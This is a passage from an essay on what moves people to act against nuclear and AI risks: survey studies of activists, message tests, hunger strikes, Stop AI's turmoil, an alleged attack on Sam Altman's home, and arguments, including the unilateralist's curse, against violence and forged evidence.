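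Both groups in Tyler and McGraw's study thought nuclear war relatively likely, so their estimates can't explain why one wrote to Congress and the other bought tinned food. They differed in what they thought could be done and whose job it was. A preliminary survey from 1985 found a similar variety in the general public. Of the groups the researchers described, "disarmists" worried most. "Hedonists" thought war highly probable and concluded that they should enjoy themselves while they could. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war quite possible and impossible to prevent, so they meant to do some good in the meantime.

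It is less clear whether a higher estimate makes people more likely to become activists. Fiske cites two studies in which activists gave a higher probability of war than non-activists did, and one of her own that suggested the opposite. Another study found that people intended to get involved if they thought a war was both likely and terrible. The evidence on efficacy is more consistent. Studies repeatedly found that activists believed citizens working together could influence the government. Fiske's 1987 review, *People's reactions to nuclear war*, identifies efficacy and salience as what distinguishes activists.

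Salience here means how often someone thinks about the issue. Activists reported thinking about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in detail, as burning buildings and people screaming, while most people thought of it in abstract terms such as "utter destruction". This is the best evidence from the period for the view that feeling leads people to act. However, regularly going to meetings about missiles will itself make someone think about missiles more often.

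#### A study that favours the estimate

Darland's master's thesis seems to contradict the emphasis on efficacy. She surveyed 34 activists from groups in East Lansing, Michigan, and 59 other people, and scored everyone on how much antinuclear activity they had done or were willing to do. The score correlated with other answers as follows.

| Measure | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with US nuclear policy | 0.74 |
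| Concern about nuclear war | 0.73 |
| Perceived likelihood of nuclear war | 0.66 |
| Conventional political participation | 0.65 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.61 |
| Sense of efficacy | 0.50 |
| Belief that protest works | 0.50 |
| Expected destruction | 0.34 |

On these figures, estimated likelihood predicts activism better than efficacy does, and feeling is somewhere in between. But the four questions on whether protest works measured efficacy unreliably, which lowers its correlation with activism. The usual correction, dividing by the square root of the scale's reliability, raises the correlation for efficacy from 0.50 to about 0.65, and the one for likelihood to only about 0.7. With just 93 people, chance could easily account for a gap that small.

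All of the correlations are also stronger than they would be in the general population, because Darland recruited committed activists and mostly inactive people, with few in between. Of the 59 non-activists, 39 were students on a course about social movements, and the activists were about nine years older on average. She acknowledged that a larger and more random sample would be useful.

Even taken at face value, the gap in estimates was modest. Darland asked how likely war was within five years, within twenty years and within the person's lifetime. Averaged over the three questions, activists' answers were somewhat above even odds and the others' somewhat below. In expected-value terms, the two groups had nearly the same reason to act, since both estimates are high enough to justify a great deal of effort if the effort works. Activists scored higher on every emotion in the questionnaire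 except depression and helplessness, which both groups reported about equally.

#### The film that was supposed to change everything

On 20 November 1983, ABC showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on Kansas. The broadcast was close to a public test of the idea that people will act once a danger feels real, and dozens of researchers measured its effects.

According to Fiske, the film and the publicity around it made people think about nuclear war much more often for several weeks. They became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival. Some felt more worried, and more of them felt hopeless. They did not change their support for arms control, their estimate of the likelihood of war or their belief that they could influence it. Congress, the White House and the newspapers received no flood of letters, though some viewers called a free phone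 number or contacted an antinuclear group, mainly to ask for information.

These results are useful because the film seems to have changed what people felt without changing their estimate, which is difficult to do on purpose. Very little political action followed. Someone who thinks feeling leads people to act could answer that the effect was too weak and brief to count as internalising anything, and that the film gave people nothing to do, in which case Witte's model predicts a poor response. The comparison between viewers and non-viewers is also imperfect, because non-viewers had heard so much about the film that they changed in some of the same ways.

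*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation from the University of Connecticut, reports an experiment in which participants received a message meant to frighten them, one meant to make them feel effective, or plain information. The frightening message increased activism among women, but men who received it did less than men in either of the other groups. A suggested explanation was that boys learn not to show fear, so frightened men turn away from whatever is frightening them. One experiment is weak evidence for such a specific claim, and the later meta-analysis found that fear appeals worked better on audiences with more women but found no reversal among men.

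The dissertation also found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to have watched *The Day After*. If this is typical, a sense of control makes people more willing to look at a danger in the first place. That would help explain Joep Meindertsma's impression that people find the risk from AI easier to take in after they hear of something that might work.

Fiske advised campaigners to keep the issue in the news and to pair frightening messages with actions that ordinary people can manage and that seem likely to work. She described this pairing as giving people efficacy, "or hope through action". Hope in this sense is both a feeling and a belief about what one's efforts can achieve, and the belief can be mistaken. A campaign may give its members hope by asking for something easy that makes no difference.

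Researchers have done surprisingly little since then to settle these questions. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched more than 18,000 records for work since the end of the Cold War and found 256 suitable articles. They report renewed interest in the subject and some progress beyond one-off studies, but no coherent research community yet.

### Warnings about AI

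Studies of AI warnings have mostly measured opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI. Respondents estimated the existential risk if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, which is an action-conditional probability. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand shifted more. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

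So an evening can change a person's p(doom) a lot, at least among people who choose to attend. For most purposes the change shouldn't matter. Someone whose threshold for supporting a treaty is 5% already had ample reason to support it before the evening. If they left at 70% and still do nothing, they are in the same position as the Americans who expected to die in a nuclear war. Agreeing that something should be a global priority takes about as little effort as supporting the freeze did.

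*From catastrophic to concrete*, a Centre for Future Generations paper written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find which warnings would get the public to do more. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. It recommends that campaigners focus on everyday harms to create political demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

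Reluctance to think about dying is a doubtful explanation for the poor result for extinction. The message mentioned death in 89 of the 248 studies of fear appeals, and the meta-analysis found no conditions under which frightening people backfired. But a heart attack is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and a doctor can say how to avoid one. The result for extinction might equally reflect disbelief or a lack of anything people can do about it.

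#### What a message test can miss

A message test can show how a broad public reacts to different warnings, which is what a campaign needs to know if it wants votes, signatures or favourable polls. It is much less informative about committed activists, because there are so few of them. Suppose a warning about extinction has no effect on nearly everyone but turns one listener in 1,000 into a full-time organiser. If all 1,063 respondents heard it, the researchers should expect to find about one such person, with a one-in-three chance of finding none. A sample of the same size from Americans in 1982 would have contained three or four of the people who marched in New York.

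Researchers would also have trouble using a survey of people's worry to identify future organisers. The founder of PauseAI's group in Phoenix worried for about a year before he began organising. A survey on the day he first heard the arguments would have counted him with everyone else who clicked "very concerned", and missed that he would later act. But a campaign can't assume that every frightening speech will produce an organiser.

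It also matters what the new supporters want. A parent who is alarmed about chatbots may ask for age limits, and a worker who fears redundancy may ask for retraining, but neither measure does much to prevent extinction. A campaign about jobs might attract five times as many people as one about extinction, but only a tenth of them might go on to support a treaty on the most powerful systems. If everyone in the extinction campaign supported the treaty, that campaign would bring in twice as many treaty supporters. If a third of the jobs campaigners supported it, the jobs campaign would bring in more. The Centre for Future Generations is betting that enough of the new supporters will go on to do so.

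#### Saying what you believe

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives nearly the opposite advice. He thinks people who fear superintelligence should say so plainly, as if it were a sensible thing to believe, instead of retreating to safer topics. He wants them to say that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity shouldn't be running it. One example he gives of what to avoid is a speaker who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because everyone can agree that this would be bad. He judges speakers by whether they have named the real problem, not by how much alarm they have caused.

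Soares also dislikes it when people who think the chance of an AI disaster is large say that AI deserves attention even if the chance is very small. This is a problem for people who reason from thresholds, such as Holly Elmore, whose point that 5% is more than enough may be a good argument but a poor opening. One reader explained that people constantly hear from conspiracy theorists, promoters of get-rich-quick schemes and others that they should act on some remote possibility because the stakes are enormous, and they have learned to ignore it.

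Soares went too far when he wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the danger is really small. Another reader had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less, and pointed out that Soares didn't need the claim. A commenter also noted that the statements Soares recommends are mostly in the first person. Someone who says "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" is giving their own view and leaves listeners free to disagree, while saying "we can all agree" puts pressure on them.

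The message test compared topics, while Soares's advice is about whether speakers hide what they believe, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A speaker who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with jobs when talking to a union. A speaker who cares only about extinction may attract a bigger crowd by talking only about jobs, but will eventually have to explain the real aim, probably when asking the crowd to support something that does nothing for their jobs.

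## When do fear or calculation lead to harmful acts?

Fear could lead people to act badly. This challenges the last premise of the argument for feeling, that people who felt the danger from AI would do the right thing. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause and puts the chance of the worst outcomes at around 60%, thinks freaking out about the danger makes activists worse at reducing it.

### Urgency and slow work

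Elmore says people drawn to PauseAI US often become frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather make a post or video that goes viral, because one person can do that in a few days. She thinks such attempts have quite a low expected value. Her own strategy takes about three to six years longer, though she expects benefits along the way, and some volunteers tell her she can't be taking the problem seriously.

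Elmore suspects that many people who panic about AI repeat a three-year deadline like a mantra, because they can put up with anything for three years if they will then either succeed or die. Some are so burnt out that they begin to see an upside to dying. Panicked people switch between short projects without sticking to a plan, and they pull calmer colleagues back into the panic because they mistake urgency for seriousness. She compares the work to a long war, in which people have to live good lives while they do their part. Her evidence comes from her own circle, and she admits to reading between the lines about people's motives.

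A reader asked Elmore whether nobody should prepare for the possibility that very little time is left. She asked in return whether the people concerned with that possibility were actually working on it or just panicking. She said that if nothing they could do would work within three years, they should do things that take longer. Her reply doesn't answer the reader if something they could do would work within that time.

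Suppose a campaigner can either run a quick project or build a local group. The group would reduce the risk five times as much as the project, but only if superintelligence is more than three years away. Building the group is better unless the chance of superintelligence within three years is above 80%, so a campaigner who puts that chance at 20% should build the group, and one who puts it at 90% should run the quick project. The reader is therefore right that some people should plan for a short deadline. But the quick project also needs someone who will finish it, and Elmore complains that panicking people don't finish things.

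### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and stopped eating. He took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He called on everyone at the company to stop its "reckless actions" immediately. In Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*, Reichstadter said that if Dario Amodei wouldn't stop, Amodei owed him an explanation in person.

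A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. "We are in an emergency", he wrote in a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Dazed reported that Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day. Trazzi stopped after doctors told him that it was dangerous, while Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Morgan (2026) writes that the strikes got a fair amount of press coverage but no response from either company.

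Reichstadter chose a tactic he knew and believed in, rather than acting in a sudden panic. He had already gone two weeks without food in 2022 to draw attention to climate change, and later that year he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. His hunger strike against Anthropic failed by the standard he had set, since the company neither stopped nor explained itself. Nobody seems to have measured whether the publicity changed any minds. But he took the physical risk himself, so if he was wrong about what a hunger strike can achieve, the mistake did very little harm to other people.

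### PauseAI, Stop AI and the law

PauseAI doesn't allow its members to break the law. Reichstadter and another member, Sam Kirchner, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent worldwide ban on AI as capable as humans. Its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and accepted arrest.

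Members planned to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried it with mixed results. In California, defendants must also show that they had no adequate legal alternative and didn't create a greater danger than the one they tried to prevent, so proving that the danger is enormous isn't enough. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a press release in which Kirchner said that he had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, and that letting it build superintelligence amounted to allowing the murder of everyone on Earth.

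In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction. He thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat, and in November he stormed out of a planning meeting. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that, according to the group, he assaulted a member who refused him access to its money and made statements "renouncing nonviolence". On 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place, after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to kill people at its offices. He had disappeared by then and was still missing in April 2026, and nobody has established what he intended to do.

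The episode also damaged the group's lawful work. Stop AI had obtained a subpoena requiring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify at its members' trial. Members say in SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* that the subpoena lapsed because Kirchner missed a court date. Hall, whom Goldman identifies as the victim of the alleged assault, spent two and a half weeks searching for Kirchner, worried he would hurt himself or someone else.

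Breaking the law doesn't necessarily lead to violence. Reichstadter broke it many times and stayed peaceful. He is no longer in Stop AI either. Goldman reports that the group said on X that it had removed him, while Morgan writes that he left amid internal disputes. PauseAI's rule does have a practical advantage, because everyone can tell whether a member has followed it. A group that allows some illegal acts has to keep deciding which ones, and its members may disagree widely about how much the emergency excuses.

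### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious case so far happened on 10 April 2026. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The home belonged to Altman, OpenAI's CEO. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (KIOS, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that police found a document on Moreno-Gama that discussed "our impending extinction".

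California prosecutors have charged him with attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. They allege that he planned the attack and wrote down his reasons. His lawyer called the case a "property crime, at best", The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports. She also said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If so, he was too ill to reason soundly. Whichever side is right, the case is little evidence of how fear of AI affects most people who feel it.

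Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Many peaceful campaigners have said the same, which is a problem for anyone who urges people to act without telling them how. He also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him it would.

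Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on campaign groups merely for existing, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can make them more extreme. Both could be right. A warning that reaches millions of people will reach some who are ill or already inclined to violence, so one alleged attack can't show how dangerous the warning is, let alone that it is false.

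The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pattern in earlier violence against new technologies. People believed a technology was doing concentrated harm and that institutions offered them no remedy, and they could see who was responsible. Campaigners can at least address the belief that there is no remedy. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said after the attack that nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

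### Are peaceful protesters under-reacting?

During the hunger strikes, an essay in UnHerd argued that the strikers were, if anything, under-reacting, because a hunger strike was a mild response if they really thought AI had a high chance of killing everyone. The writer thinks even a 25% chance of extinction is at least a thousand times too high, which puts his own estimate at 0.025% or less. But he accepts that if the chance were high, governments could reasonably agree to ban research on the most advanced AI and bomb data centres that broke the ban.

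Some people use a cruder version of this as a taunt, saying that anyone who really believed in AI doom would be attacking AI companies, so peaceful campaigners must be insincere. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post by someone who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, replies that the people worried about extinction have been solidly opposed to violence. Like Tyler Cowen's question about investments, the taunt uses what people do to judge what they believe.

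Someone who argues from "the risk is high" to "I should do something drastic" needs at least three more premises:

- The act would lower the risk.
- Its benefits would outweigh its side effects and whatever else the person could have achieved with the same effort.
- No moral constraint forbids it.

The UnHerd essay makes a reasonable case for a treaty, because one that binds every major government might remove a large fraction of the risk. A lone protester cannot reduce the risk by nearly as much, however high it is.

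In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals as ineffective, although his estimate of the danger is about as high as anyone's. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, which publishes readings of such essays, he argues that stopping one company, one researcher or one country's data centres would not change the overall course of events, because others would carry on. He thinks only an international treaty restricting the specialised hardware behind the most advanced AI could change it, and that no individual can bring about such a treaty by force.

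Yudkowsky has supported the use of force by states to uphold such a treaty, which critics sometimes treat as a contradiction. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that taxes depend on a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky once took this to mean that all government is violence, but he now sees an important difference between state force under a treaty and violence by individuals. A treaty can specify in advance what will lead to force, so everyone can avoid it by complying. Someone who works at an AI company can't make any such bargain with an attacker acting alone.

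Readers disagreed about whether violence works in general. One argued that studies showing that the public turns against violent groups may suffer from publication bias, since hardly anyone would want to publish the opposite result. That may be so, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on those studies, because even if violence frightened one company into closing, its competitors would still be there.

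Violence could also raise the risk of extinction. On the day of the attack on Altman's home, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she ended up answering questions about the suspect. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* addresses people who think doom is so likely that they have nothing to lose. It argues that even raising the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% would be catastrophic. That increase would halve humanity's chance of survival and add 80 million deaths in expectation.

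### A calculation that permits a lie

People can also talk themselves into a harmful act while they are quite calm. Clara, an invented campaigner, considers forging an email that shows an AI company covering up a near-disaster. She thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rescuing a future that was heading for doom, by alarming governments into signing a treaty. She also thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a future that was heading for survival, because a forgery that somebody exposes would discredit honest warnings. Her probability of extinction by 2036 is 95%. The difference her forgery makes is therefore

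$$D = 0.95 \times 0.0001 - 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.000045$$

That is 360,000 lives saved in expectation, so Clara concludes that she ought to forge the email. But if the probability of extinction is 30%, the same forgery raises it by 0.00067, an expected loss of about 5.4 million lives. The forgery breaks even when the probability is about 91%. If Clara allows a one-in-ten chance that 30% is the right figure, her estimate drops to 88.5% and the forgery does more harm than good in expectation.

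The other numbers in the sum are guesses too, and someone who is pleased with a plan will probably overestimate its chance of success. Fear may have raised the 95%, as Elmore suspects it raised her own estimate. Clara has also given honesty no value in the sum. Many people would say she shouldn't forge evidence even if the sum came out in favour, just as a doctor shouldn't kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

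Someone who cares only about expected value has a reason to adopt a similar rule. Clara can't reliably distinguish the rare cases where a forgery would help from the many where it would only seem to help. If she never forges evidence, she may lose a little in the rare cases, but she avoids much larger losses in the others. The argument for a firm rule against violence is even stronger, because a mistake can kill people and can't be undone.

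### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people with good motives will do too many harmful things if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016).

Suppose five officials each have a secret draft of a treaty on AI, and any one of them could leak it. A leak would be as likely to rescue talks that were going to fail as to wreck talks that were going to succeed, so it can be expected to help only if the talks are more likely to fail than to succeed. The officials put the chance of failure at 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 60%. The average, 37%, favors secrecy, and four of them keep the draft secret. The fifth leaks it, so the outcome for everyone depends on the highest estimate in the group.

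Auctions have the same problem. The winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Bostrom and colleagues put this into a simple model. Each person estimates the value of an act with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a probability p = 15.9% of mistaking the act for a good one. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

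$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

| People who could act alone | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In the model, people who overestimate the act's value have more influence than those who underestimate it, because one person's choice not to act doesn't stop anyone else from acting. This is true even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action.

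A single person can also block something that everyone else supports. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Similarly, if an AI treaty needs every major government's signature, the government with the lowest estimate of the danger can block it.

The curse applies to AI companies as well as to activists. If ten companies could each build superintelligence, the one that thought it safest would probably build it first, however worried the other nine were. The curse arises even when everyone is trying to do good, and commercial pressure would make it worse. An activist who acts alone because a company is doing so may be making the same mistake they accuse the company of.

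### The remedy, and what it costs when the outlier is right

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can start by sharing information and reasons with the others, which may settle the disagreement. The officials might find that the one at 60% has heard something the others haven't.

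If they can't talk, each can correct for the curse alone by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. Suppose the true values of possible acts are spread around zero as widely as people's errors in estimating them. Then each of two people should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who learn from the inaction of others largely escape the problem. For example, an official who notices that four colleagues have had the draft for months without leaking it learns something about their views.

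People can also keep their own opinions and still let the group decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though they don't expect anyone to adopt it. They recommend that people "comply in action, defy in thought". By that principle, Clara can keep telling people the danger is 95%, but she shouldn't use a method that almost everyone else in her movement rejects.

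In the model, a majority vote among five people cuts the chance of carrying out the harmful act from 58% to about 3%. If the act instead has a value of +1, someone will almost certainly do it without a vote, and a vote blocks it only about 3% of the time. These figures assume that everyone's errors are independent. If four people share a mistake that the fifth has noticed, a vote will stop the fifth every time. Roger Boisjoly was right to oppose the space shuttle launch, but managers who all wanted it to go ahead overruled him.

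Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had followed an imagined vote among that group. Many other advances have come from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this point to argue that society would lose more than it gained by discouraging such people.

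Bostrom and colleagues answer that history may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, and that the curse partly corrected for this. The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Ellsberg might have won if the vote had included the American public as well as the officials.

Jacob Coxon's thread was a small act of this kind. Hundreds of people at the AI companies could have written something similar, and hardly any did. If asked to vote, his colleagues might have opposed it, although Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him, but the people whose lives were at stake might well have supported it. He also imposed little risk on others, because readers who thought he was wrong could say so, and many did. People have no such chance to object to a firebomb, or to a forged email they believe is real.
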